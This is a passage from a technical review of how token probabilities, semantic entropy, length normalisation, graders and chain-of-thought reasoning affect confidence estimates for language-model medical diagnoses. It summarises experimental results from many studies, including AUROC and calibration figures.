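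They then replaced only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase under the model. On science questions, accuracy rose by about 8 points in the smallest model and 14 in the two larger ones. Part of this gain is automatic, since the highest of several scores can't be lower than the original. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points. Open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters were also sensitive to wording. Janeiro and colleagues recommend scoring every option by its most probable paraphrase, which makes sense for testing whether a model has learned a fact. To measure confidence in a diagnosis, though, we need to add up the probabilities of all its wordings. In case A, the most probable wording has a probability of 0.35, and the four wordings together have 0.90.

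Rewording a question can also shift probability between phrases that mean the same thing. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, illustrates this with "urgent review" and "immediate escalation", which in the example express the same assessment of a patient. Their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt with the same information. The most likely phrase changes, but their combined probability stays at 0.60.

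### Two diagnosis queries repeated 500 times

Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, measured how much newer models' answers vary. They took synthetic patient records, hid about half the symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. For the repetition experiment, they randomly picked two queries, whose correct diagnoses were acute viral pharyngitis (a sore throat caused by a virus) and ischaemic heart disease (in which the heart muscle gets too little blood).

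Five models answered each of two incomplete queries 500 times in each of three configurations, for a total of 15,000 answers. They answered the query directly, after rephrasing it, or after a separate program had asked follow-up questions to recover missing symptoms. The researchers calculated the entropy over the exact diagnosis strings and again over their clinical categories. The table shows the results in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats), averaged over the five models and two queries.

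| Configuration | Entropy over exact strings | Entropy over clinical categories |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Rephrased query | 1.27 | 0.34 |
| Follow-up questions first | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Rephrasing the query added much variation in the strings but almost none in the categories. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a real counterpart to cases A and B. After rephrasing, it gave 11 different strings for the throat patient and 9 for the heart patient. The string entropies were 2.09 and 2.04 bits, so by that measure it was slightly less certain about the throat patient. But all 11 strings for the throat patient belonged to one category, so the category entropy was zero, compared with 0.51 bits for the heart patient.

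String entropy can also reflect real disagreement. GPT-5.5's direct answers for the heart patient had a string entropy of 1.23 bits and a category entropy of 1.13, so nearly all of the variation was between categories. Claude's answers for the throat patient had a string entropy of 2.09 bits, but none of that variation was between categories. Someone who saw only the string entropies couldn't distinguish the two cases.

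The drop from one entropy to the other probably overstates the effect of wording, because the categories are broad. In the full test of 1,034 queries, 75% to 84% of the direct answers fell in the right category, but only 27% to 46% fell in the right group of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard system of diagnosis codes. Some of Claude's 11 strings may therefore have named different diseases. The researchers checked the category assignments themselves, without independent review by clinicians.

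The low figures in the last row of the table also need careful interpretation, because the program ran its follow-up questions once and reused the result for all 500 repetitions. It also gave the model candidate diagnoses to choose from, which restricts the wording much as exam options do. Even so, Mistral Large returned three different strings for the heart patient, with a string entropy of 1.15 bits and a category entropy of zero. The direct prompt asked for diagnosis names and codes in a fixed format, so answers in ordinary sentences would presumably vary more.

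With 500 repetitions, the entropies for these two queries are fairly precise, and one clear case is enough to show that strings can vary widely within one category. Two queries are too few to show how common this is across medicine or which entropy is better at finding errors. Comparing how well they find errors would take hundreds of answers marked right or wrong. For the throat patient, several models wrote "acute tonsillitis" all 500 times, so both entropies were zero even though the diagnosis was wrong.

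### Which answers count as the same diagnosis

Someone has to decide which wordings mean the same thing before their probabilities can be added up. "PE" can mean pulmonary embolism, but in notes about a pregnant patient it may stand for pre-eclampsia, a disorder involving high blood pressure. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as the same if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" alone implies nothing about France, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

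The entropy depends heavily on which answers are judged to mean the same thing. In their example, a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94 nats. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the entropy over meanings is 0.33. The same probabilities could belong to "pneumonia", "community-acquired pneumonia" (pneumonia that a patient caught outside hospital) and "pulmonary embolism". A strict test of mutual implication would separate the first two, because pneumonia isn't always community-acquired, and the entropy would be 0.94. A doctor whose patient fell ill at home would probably count them as one diagnosis, which would make it 0.33.

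Farquhar and colleagues found an error of this kind in their own results. Their method treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched, and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. The exact day probably didn't matter for that question, though it might have for another. In medicine, too, whether extra detail matters depends on the decision.

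| Two answers | A decision for which they are the same | A decision for which they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia; community-acquired pneumonia | Whether to order a chest X-ray | Which antibiotic to give, since pneumonia caught in hospital often needs a broader one |
| Heart failure; severe aortic stenosis, a narrowed valve that can cause it | Whether to order an ultrasound scan of the heart | Whether to replace the valve |
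| Viral upper respiratory infection; acute viral pharyngitis | Whether to prescribe antibiotics | Which diagnosis code to record |
| Stage I colon cancer; stage IV colon cancer | Whether to refer the patient to a cancer team | Whether surgery alone is likely to be enough |
| Broken left hip; broken right hip | Whether to admit the patient | Where to operate |

Heart failure and aortic stenosis raise a further difficulty because a patient can have both. A model that divides its probability between them may be describing one illness at two levels, the syndrome and its cause. Entropy treats the groups as competing alternatives, so it would count this as uncertainty. (Answers that list several diagnoses have a related problem.)

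General-purpose tools for comparing answers handle such pairs badly. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested two kinds on general questions. Sentence encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs of answers that contradicted each other on the key fact. Models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another gave only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length. An encoder might therefore treat answers naming the left hip and the right hip as the same, while an implication model might treat "PE" and a full sentence naming a pulmonary embolism as different. Hoche and colleagues also trained their own encoder to compare answers, and it worked slightly worse without the question in all 18 combinations of model and dataset.

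Medical studies draw the line in different places:

- The grouping prompt in *Calibrated?* (2026) merges answers with the same diagnosis or class of drug even if they differ in detail. The paper calls this kind of grouping "inherently underdetermined".
- *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) groups statements from medical dialogues, and its prompt separates those that differ in severity or type of pain.
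- *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) merges two diagnosis labels if a model gives at least a 0.7 probability that each implies the other, whatever the clinical decision.
- In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, radiologists settled the uncertain cases when marking answers right or wrong, but the models themselves judged which answers to group.

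*MTDiag* (2026) proposes a more systematic approach, which measures how far apart two answers are in the ICD-10 hierarchy of diagnosis codes. If a model answers "acute myocardial infarction" (a heart attack) and the reference names a specific type in a specific artery, the method treats the answer as too general instead of wrong. This is fairer than all-or-nothing marking, but diagnoses that are close in the hierarchy can still differ in clinically important ways. The codes for the main types of heart attack all begin with I21, although one type usually calls for opening the artery at once and another often allows more time. In the American version of ICD-10, the codes for a fracture of the neck of the left femur and the same fracture on the right differ only in the sixth character.

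Grouping answers by loose similarity can also give different groups depending on the order of the answers. "Pneumonia" is close to both "community-acquired pneumonia" and "hospital-acquired pneumonia", which are different diagnoses. If a program compares each new answer with just one member of each existing group, as Farquhar and colleagues do, a lenient rule will group all three together when "pneumonia" comes first but may separate them when it comes later.

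Dixon argues that researchers should list the states that matter for their application before they group any phrases, and keep a separate category for wording that fits none of them. For a diagnosis, this could mean grouping two answers if a clinician would take the same action after either one. Such groups are always consistent, because every answer leads to one action (which may be to ask for more detail). But the resulting confidence applies only to that action. A model could give a total probability of 0.95 to illnesses that don't need antibiotics, with that probability split evenly among them.

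Marking the answers requires the same choice. On the 1,034 queries of Abbasian and colleagues, GPT-5.5's direct answers were right 80.9% of the time when marked by clinical category, 27.2% by ICD group and 1.6% by exact name. Under the exact-name rule, even synonyms counted as wrong. A model that reported a confidence of 0.8 for every answer would look almost perfectly calibrated by category and far too confident by exact name.

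## How the length of an answer changes its likelihood

Answers that name the same diagnosis can differ in length, and longer answers tend to have lower sequence likelihoods. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the likelihood is 0.59 for an answer of 5 tokens, 0.12 for 20 tokens and 0.005 for 50, whether or not the answer is true.

For a breathless patient, a model could write "Pulmonary embolism" or "Probably a pulmonary embolism, but she needs a CT scan to confirm it and to rule out pneumonia". Many doctors would find the second answer more useful. But if each token has a probability of 0.9, the two-token first answer has a likelihood of 0.81, while the second, at about 20 tokens, has a likelihood of 0.12. At that probability per token, a hospital that rejected every answer with a likelihood below 0.5 would accept nothing longer than six tokens. A 50-token answer would need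 about 0.99 per token to match the likelihood of a five-token answer at 0.9 per token.

### What averaging does instead

Length-normalised likelihood, the usual remedy, has the opposite fault. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the token that decides the diagnosis and 0.99 to every other token.

| Tokens in the answer | Sequence likelihood | Length-normalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|
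| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

The uncertainty about the diagnosis is the same in every row, but the average rises from 0.30 to 0.98 as predictable words dilute it. Anyone could raise the figure just by asking the model to answer in full sentences. (When every reply follows one exam template, the replies have nearly the same length, so this fault hardly affects their ranking.)

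Some algebra shows why neither score isolates the diagnosis. Write $a$ for the part of the negative log-probability that comes from uncertainty about the diagnosis, and $b$ for the amount that each token adds whatever the diagnosis. For an answer of $L$ tokens,

$$-\log P = a + bL, \qquad \frac{-\log P}{L} = b + \frac{a}{L}$$

In the table, $a$ is 1.19 and $b$ is 0.01. The total grows with length because of $bL$, and the average shrinks because it spreads $a$ over more tokens. Dividing by $L$ makes answers of different lengths comparable only if $a$ is zero, meaning uncertainty builds up at a steady rate throughout the answer.

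According to Kuhn and colleagues, normalising by length amounts to assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. They say this is sometimes roughly true, but that longer answers may really be more uncertain when the reference answers are short. In their tests, normalising had no effect on TriviaQA, where most reference answers are a word or a very short phrase, but a large effect on CoQA, which has both short and longer answers.

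A long name can inflate the average as easily as a long sentence. Suppose a model begins "Guillain-Barré syndrome" with a token at 0.30 and finishes the name with three tokens at 0.99. The average is 0.73. If it answers "gout" for another patient, with a single token at 0.30, the average is 0.30. *LBR* (2026), a study of language models that recommend items to users, found this bias in practice. Normalising shifted the recommendations towards items with longer names, because those names contained more tokens that were easy to predict from the ones before. Removing the normalisation didn't solve the problem either. (Weighting tokens by their relevance is another possible remedy.)

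Tokens also tend to become more predictable as a text goes on. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) examines a system that gives each input to a small model first and passes it to a larger one if the small model's confidence is low. In French-to-English translation, the system passed on too many inputs with long outputs when it measured confidence by the summed log-probability, and too many with short outputs when it used the average per token. The average token probability rose with the token's position, which gives long outputs a higher average. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports the same steady rise in the responses of reasoning models.

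Neither rule was reliably better in the cascade. Gupta and colleagues measured the quality of the combined system's answers as it passed on more questions. Compared with choosing those questions at random, the sum did 13% worse on TriviaQA and the average did 4% better. On the French translations, the sum did 3% better and the average did 1% worse.

*MARS* (2024) points out that the average is also not a probability. For the breathless patient, the length-normalised likelihoods of "Acute pulmonary embolism" and "Pulmonary embolism" are 0.71 and 0.52, which add up to 1.23, more than 1. Adding the averages for different wordings of a diagnosis therefore does not give the probability of its meaning, although researchers sometimes put these averages into entropy formulas as if they were probabilities.

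### Where length normalisation came from

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, introduced length normalisation to uncertainty measurement. They reasoned that a distribution over long sequences can have higher entropy than one over short sequences. To compare the two, they used the entropy per symbol, known in information theory as the entropy rate.

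They tested the idea on speech recognition and translation with ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. They measured the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much average quality improves as a user discards the least certain outputs. The ratio is 0 if the outputs are discarded in random order and 100 if the order is perfect. Normalising the negative log-probability for length raised the ratio from 56.3 to 68.5 on the cleaner LibriSpeech recordings, from 26.6 to 66.8 on the AMI speech collection, and from 30.7 to 46.6 on news translated from English into German.

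These gains are large, but the assumption fits these tasks better than it fits diagnosis. A transcript has to follow the recording word by word, so a mistake can happen almost anywhere and uncertainty probably builds up fairly steadily, whereas most of the risk of error in a diagnosis lies in a few words.

Malinin and Gales also report an exception. They gave French sentences to a system built to translate from English and tested whether high uncertainty could identify the French input. The AUROC was 0.51 without normalisation and 0.22 with it, so normalising made the system appear more certain about French than about ordinary English. The system often just copied the French words. They suggest this is probably because a longer sentence gives the system more chances to fail to copy a word, and averaging hides the burst of uncertainty that each failure produces. Averaging could also hide uncertainty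 about a diagnosis in a long, fluent answer.

Researchers still disagree about when to normalise probabilities for length. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the geometric mean to reduce bias towards shorter or longer answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers. On five sets of short answers, the choice changed the AUROC of its own score, which compares several sampled answers, by no more than 0.01. *UMAS* (2026), which measures confidence in systems of several cooperating models, keeps the raw log-probability even though the outputs vary greatly in length, because normalising lowered the AUROC of its score.

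### Measuring the dependence and subtracting it

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* measured how much each score still depends on length. The researchers took random samples of 2,000 examples from eight translation sets, a set of news summaries and a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted a straight line to each uncertainty score as a function of output length. The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B. A positive slope means that longer outputs look less certain in the first three columns of figures, and that they are better in the last column.

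| Task | Sequence likelihood | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Quality of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | +0.445 | −0.076 | −0.113 | −0.027 |
| News summaries | +0.142 | −0.261 | −0.283 | +0.062 |
| School mathematics | +0.418 | −0.109 | −0.098 | −0.277 |

Longer outputs look less certain in all three tasks when measured by sequence likelihood, as $a + bL$ predicts, but more certain when measured by the two averages, as $b + a/L$ predicts.

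The correction subtracts the fitted line from the score. For an uncertainty score $u$ and an output of $L$ tokens,

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the slope and intercept. If $u$ is the negative log-probability and $a$ is unrelated to length, then $\alpha$ estimates $b$. What remains is $a$ minus its average, which is the part that a doctor would want to know about. The fit needs a collection of outputs from the same task, but nobody has to mark them right or wrong.

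The results improved on most translation sets. With one of the three quality measures, the prediction rejection ratio (where 1 is perfect) rose by an average of 0.09 for sequence likelihood, 0.05 for perplexity and 0.08 for mean token entropy. In one extreme case, the ratio for sequence likelihood rose from 0.19 to 0.47 on Llama's translations from Finnish. A score based on the word overlap between several sampled answers hardly changed, because it already depended little on length.

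Subtracting the whole trend is right only if length is unrelated to quality. The researchers treat this as true for translation, but their results are less clear. For Llama, 14 of the 24 slopes relating translation quality to length are statistically significant, though most are small.

For summaries and mathematics, where length and quality really are linked, they fitted a second line that predicts quality from length and used it to restore the part of the trend that reflects quality. This step requires marked answers. On the mathematics problems, the full correction raised the ratio by 0.09 for perplexity and 0.08 for mean token entropy, but did not raise it for sequence likelihood. A likely reason is that longer solutions were wrong more often, and sequence likelihood already penalised them, while perplexity had favoured them.

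The correction removes a misleading trend, but it also uses marked answers to learn how length predicts errors. Either or both of these could therefore explain the gain for perplexity on mathematics. A comparison with length alone would have helped to separate the two effects. None of the tasks was medical, so a hospital would have to fit both lines using its own kind of questions.

### When the grader also favours short answers

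All these comparisons depend on knowing which answers are good, and an automatic grader that compares each answer with a reference may also favour certain lengths. A common choice, ROUGE-L F1, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. The score is twice the number of words in that series, divided by the total number of words in the two texts. If the reference is "pulmonary embolism", the answer "pulmonary embolism" scores 1, while "the most likely diagnosis is pulmonary embolism" scores about 0.44, although both name the same condition.

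| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Pulmonary embolism" | Yes | 1.00 |
| "The most likely diagnosis is an acute pulmonary embolism." | Yes | 0.36 |
| "The most likely diagnosis is an acute pulmonary embolism. She needs a CT scan to confirm it." | Yes | 0.21 |
| "Pulmonary oedema" (fluid in the lungs) | No | 0.50 |

With a pass mark of 0.3, the most helpful answer fails and the wrong one passes. Sequence likelihood also tends to be higher for short answers, so it will often match this grader's results because of length rather than the diagnosis.

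Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how a grader's errors affect the AUROC. Let $A$ be the true AUROC of a confidence score. Let $t$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $s$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the confidence score, their formula simplifies to

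$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(t + s - 1)$$

With a true AUROC of 0.80 and both shares, $t$ and $s$, at 0.9, the measured AUROC is 0.74. Errors of this kind move every score's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the best score still has the highest measured AUROC in a large enough test, provided $t + s$ is above 1.

The ranking is no longer reliable if the grader's errors are related to the score. The measured AUROC is too high when the grader wrongly passes more of the answers with high confidence scores, and too low when it wrongly fails more of them. In an extreme case, suppose half the answers of every length are right, but the grader passes all those under ten words and fails the rest. A "confidence score" based only on word count, with shorter answers scoring higher, would have a measured AUROC of 1 and a true AUROC of 0.5.

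Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods under seven graders. They used four sets of general questions and four models with about 7 billion parameters, and told the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence. Changing only the grader changed which method looked best. Counts of tokens or characters did well under graders based on word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last under language models that judged whether an answer agreed with the reference. The relative performance of sequence likelihood and perplexity also changed a great deal with the grader.

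People then marked 450 of the answers, with four annotators for each. The model judges' marks matched theirs most closely. For ROUGE-L F1 and one of the similarity models, agreement depended heavily on the pass mark, and the best pass mark varied between question sets. All 450 answers came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the human check is narrower than the main experiment.

One version of ROUGE-L counts only how much of the reference appears in the answer, so the answer's length does not affect the score, and all three correct answers in the table would score 1. This version agreed with people less well than the model judges did, and a model could exploit it by naming several diseases along with the right one.

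Santilli and colleagues recommend model judges, but advise checking them against human marks before using them on a new task. They also warn against using the same model to grade the answers and produce the confidence score, since the two could share errors. Word choice, like length, may affect both the score and the grade. An unusual term such as "lung embolism" can lower an answer's probability and also reduce its overlap with the reference. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) examines how flawed grading affects comparisons of these methods and proposes alternative measures of correctness.

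*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures this effect. When Mistral 7B answered questions from Google searches, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L as the grader and 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini. This is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower value. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of perplexity, averaged over three sets of questions, was nearly the same with both graders, at 0.715 with ROUGE-L and 0.725 with GPT-4o-mini. The distortion can therefore be severe, but it depends on the model.

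In another test, the researchers repeated sentences within Mistral's answers, which made them longer without changing the facts. With four repetitions, the measured AUROC on the search questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

### Harder questions and longer answers

Some of the link between length and error is real. Even with labels from the model judge, wrong answers in *The Illusion of Progress* tended to be longer. When the prompt included five worked examples, the length of a single answer predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. Perplexity reached 0.784 for Llama but 0.635 for Mistral, so answer length predicted Mistral's errors better than its token probabilities did.

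Longer answers may be wrong more often for several reasons. A hard problem may need more steps, each of which can go wrong, as in school mathematics. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that models hedge and elaborate more when they are uncertain. Gupta and colleagues found that the longest translations from their small model often repeated themselves, which made them good candidates to pass to the larger model.

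In tests by Santilli and colleagues, length ranked last among the methods when models judged the answers. That result can be consistent with these findings, because a method can rank last and still do better than chance. The instruction to write one brief sentence also probably left less variation in length to learn from, whereas the models in *The Illusion of Progress* often ignored requests to be brief. How informative length is therefore depends on the model and the prompt. If a hospital used length as a warning sign, changing its instructions to the model could make that sign useless.

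A better grader removes the artefact but not the real link, so researchers also need to know whether a score adds any information beyond length. *UMAS* checked this by sorting the questions in each of 20 settings into four groups by answer length and calculating the AUROC within each group. Length alone had an average AUROC of 0.663 over all the answers and 0.560 within the groups, where length varied little. The AUROC of a score that worked only because it tracked length would fall in the same way. A medical study could run this check on answers marked by clinicians to see whether token probabilities can separate right diagnoses from wrong ones when the answers are about equally long.

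## Why a wrong diagnosis can have high token probabilities

Even when two answers are equally long, the wrong one can have the higher token probabilities. Each token's probability depends on the text before it, and by the time a model names a diagnosis, that text may have made one diagnosis almost certain to come next. Training can also make a model put nearly all its probability on one answer even when the evidence is balanced.

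### Finishing a name that has already begun

The wrong diagnosis "Anticholinergic toxicity" (poisoning by drugs that block acetylcholine) had an average token probability of 0.754. Ren and colleagues traced this high average to how the name splits into five tokens. The model was very uncertain about the first token, "Ant", but after writing it, gave the other four high probabilities.

Suppose that "Ant" had a probability of 0.10 and each of the other four tokens had 0.92. The average would be about 0.756, close to the reported 0.754, but the probability of the whole name would be only 0.10 × 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.07. The average is more than ten times as high because four of its five terms mostly measure how predictable the rest of the spelling is. A model given no information about the patient would presumably finish "Antichol" in the same way.

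The later tokens can still carry some medical information. "Antidepressant overdose" might also start with the token "Ant", so the second token would help distinguish the two diagnoses. The last token determines whether the answer says "toxicity" or a word such as "syndrome", which would name much the same condition.

The uncertain token may not be the first one in a diagnosis. Hyperkalaemia (too much potassium in the blood) and hypernatraemia (too much sodium) both begin with "hyper". If the tokenizer split both names after those letters, a model that gave each diagnosis a probability of about one half would give "hyper" a probability near 1. The uncertainty would only appear at the next token, so a program that always read the first token would miss it.

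A diagnosis is also easy to predict if the model has already written it in full. For example, a model might begin "This looks like a pulmonary embolism", where the token that decides the diagnosis has a probability of 0.40. It then explains its answer and ends with "Diagnosis: pulmonary embolism". The same token might now have a probability of 0.99 because the model is repeating itself. A program that reads only the last line would report 0.99 instead of 0.40.

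### One line of reasoning among many

Many models write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they answer. These models arrive at a diagnosis over hundreds of tokens of reasoning, and the final answer mostly repeats it.

To find the probability that a model gives to a diagnosis $d$ for a case $x$, we have to add up all the reasoning $r$ that it could have written:

$$P(d \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(d \mid r, x)$$

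The token probabilities of the final answer give only the last factor, and only for the one line of reasoning that the model happened to write. For the patient who became breathless after a hip replacement, the sum might look like this:

| Where the reasoning leads | Probability of such reasoning | Probability of "pulmonary embolism" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blood clot, because of the recent surgery | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
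| Pneumonia, because of the sharp pain and breathlessness | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| A heart attack, because of the chest pain and her age | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| All reasoning | 1.00 | | 0.500 |

If the model follows the first line of reasoning, it gives embolism a token probability of 0.99, although its overall probability for that diagnosis is 0.50. If it follows the second, it may give pneumonia 0.99 as well. Suppose it always gives 0.99 to the diagnosis its reasoning favours, and the patient does have an embolism. Half of its answers would then be wrong, but they would have the same token probability as the right ones.

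The 0.99 is a correct probability, but it describes how well the answer fits the reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) draws a related distinction between confidence before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, a confidence score estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem. Afterward, it estimates how likely this particular answer is to be right, given the reasoning. *CALIBER* trains models to give both scores, each with its own training target.

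Reasoning can uncover real evidence, so it should sometimes raise a model's confidence. But the answer's token probability is conditional on the reasoning, even when the reasoning is wrong. If the model misread the record and reasoned from a swollen calf that the patient doesn't have, "embolism" could still have a probability of 0.99.

Multiplying by the probability of the reasoning text doesn't solve the problem, because any long text has a tiny probability. Each row of the table represents too many such texts to list. Researchers instead estimate the sum by running the model many times and counting how often each diagnosis appears, but this can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

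### Experiments with and without reasoning

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured how reasoning changes the probability of an answer letter. They gave seven models more than 15,000 questions from 57 subjects. Each model answered each question twice, once with only a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and raised it more when the option was wrong. The increase may have been smaller for right answers partly because they started with higher probabilities and had less room to rise.

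The table shows the expected calibration error. The last two columns cover only the questions on which the model chose the same option both times.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, with reasoning | Same option, direct | Same option, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2-11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
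| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Over all the questions, calibration improved in the two OpenAI models, probably because reasoning made them more accurate. The answers are the same in the last two columns, so accuracy can't have changed. Calibration error still rose in all seven models, though by only 0.02 for GPT-4o, so the rise must come from the probabilities.

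Reasoning before answering may raise the probability of an answer even when the reasoning doesn't support it. In one example, a model had to choose which of four options is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning described all four as symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), but it then chose bradycardia, the correct answer. Its probability for that option was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered without reasoning first.

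Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested the explanation more directly in models that answer questions about images. They measured how well the sequence likelihood of the final answer ranked right answers above wrong ones, using the prediction rejection ratio, where 0 is a random order and 1 is perfect. When Qwen3-VL-8B solved visual mathematics problems, reasoning raised its accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4% but lowered the ratio from 0.432 to 0.219. A version of the model trained to reason got 80.3% right, but its ratio was 0.011, so its likelihoods were almost useless for finding the remaining errors. The ratio fell less on a set of expert-level questions, from 0.450 to 0.357 in the version trained to reason.

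Welch and colleagues then took 3,900 general-knowledge questions about images for which the model's reasoning contained its final answer. They masked every mention of that answer in the reasoning, kept the final answer itself fixed, and recalculated its likelihood.

| Text before the final answer | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 |
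| Reasoning with as many random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Masking the answer restored most of the lost ranking quality, while masking random tokens restored much less. This is good evidence that the model's mentions of the answer had inflated the answer's likelihood. The length of the reasoning can't explain the inflation, since longer reasoning generally came with lower confidence. The test is less clear on the mathematics problems, where masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it damaged the calculation.

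Answer probabilities can become so high that they no longer vary. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Qwen3-8B-Thinking solved 81.0% of a set of hard arithmetic problems, and the calibration error of its answer tokens was 0.190, exactly what it would be if the model gave every answer a probability of 1. The same was true on two easier sets.

Averaging the token probabilities over the reasoning as well as the answer gave a lower calibration error in all 15 combinations of model and problem set, but this improvement was partly luck. With this method, Llama 3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.053 on one of the easier sets, where its accuracy was 82.4%, and 0.457 on the hard one, where its accuracy was 35.0%. These figures suggest that the average score stayed near 0.8 on both sets, which happened to be close to the accuracy on the easier one. The reasoning still contained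 some information about whether the answer was correct, because the running average tended to rise during a response when the final answer was right and fall when it was wrong.

Reading the probabilities slightly earlier doesn't necessarily help. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) cut off the reasoning at 95% of its length and asked the model for its current answer. On a set of difficult questions, Gemini 3 Flash's option probabilities at that point had an AUROC of about 0.52, close to chance, because the model often hadn't settled on an option. After the full reasoning, the AUROC was 0.58.

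Reasoning also removed the advantage that token probabilities usually had over stated confidence. In four models that answered without reasoning, the AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for the probability of the chosen option and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. With reasoning, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning can improve the calibration of stated confidence, although the models still rarely stated confidence below 55%.

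Stated confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether an answer is right. When Kumaran later asked each model whether to show its answer to a user or withhold it, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

These experiments used multiple-choice questions, images, arithmetic and general knowledge, so they don't show how large the effect is in open-ended diagnosis. But the cause isn't specific to those subjects. If a model writes a paragraph in favour of pneumonia before naming it, that paragraph makes the word "pneumonia" more probable, whether or not the patient has it.

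### How training can reward certainty

Models can be overconfident even when they answer without writing any reasoning. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested 2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on 187 questions about causes and 250 about the validity of arguments. They told the models to answer directly and recorded the probability of the deciding word, such as "yes" or "valid". The first answers were right 62% to 70% of the time, but the median probability of the deciding word was above 0.995 in three of the four combinations of model and task, and 0.93 in the fourth.

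Accuracy rose with token probability but was well below it except at values above 0.99999. A high probability also did not mean that a model would keep its answer. When the researchers wrote "Please think again carefully", GPT-4 Turbo changed 88% of its answers about arguments, including 83% of those that had been right, while GPT-4o changed 18%.

Training can lead a model to give a wrong diagnosis high token probabilities. In pretraining, the model learns to predict existing text, and the result is called a base model. The penalty for each token is the negative log-probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, known as the cross-entropy loss. The later stages, together called post-training, often reward good answers instead.

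The two kinds of training favour different probabilities. Suppose that a certain kind of case has two possible diagnoses, and that the more common one is right 60% of the time. If a model gives it a probability $q$, the average loss and the average reward (with one point for a right answer) are

$$\text{loss} = -0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q), \qquad \text{reward} = 0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$$

| Probability $q$ of the more common diagnosis | Average loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
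|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| 0.70 | 0.696 | 0.540 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.598 |

The loss is lowest when $q$ is 0.60, the true rate. The reward keeps rising until $q$ is 1, as in Wagner and Abend's biased-coin example. Real post-training is usually less extreme because developers tend to limit how far the model can move from its starting point.

OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) compared the model's probabilities with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, using only the probabilities of the answer letters. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match clearly worse.

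### When models are calibrated over meanings

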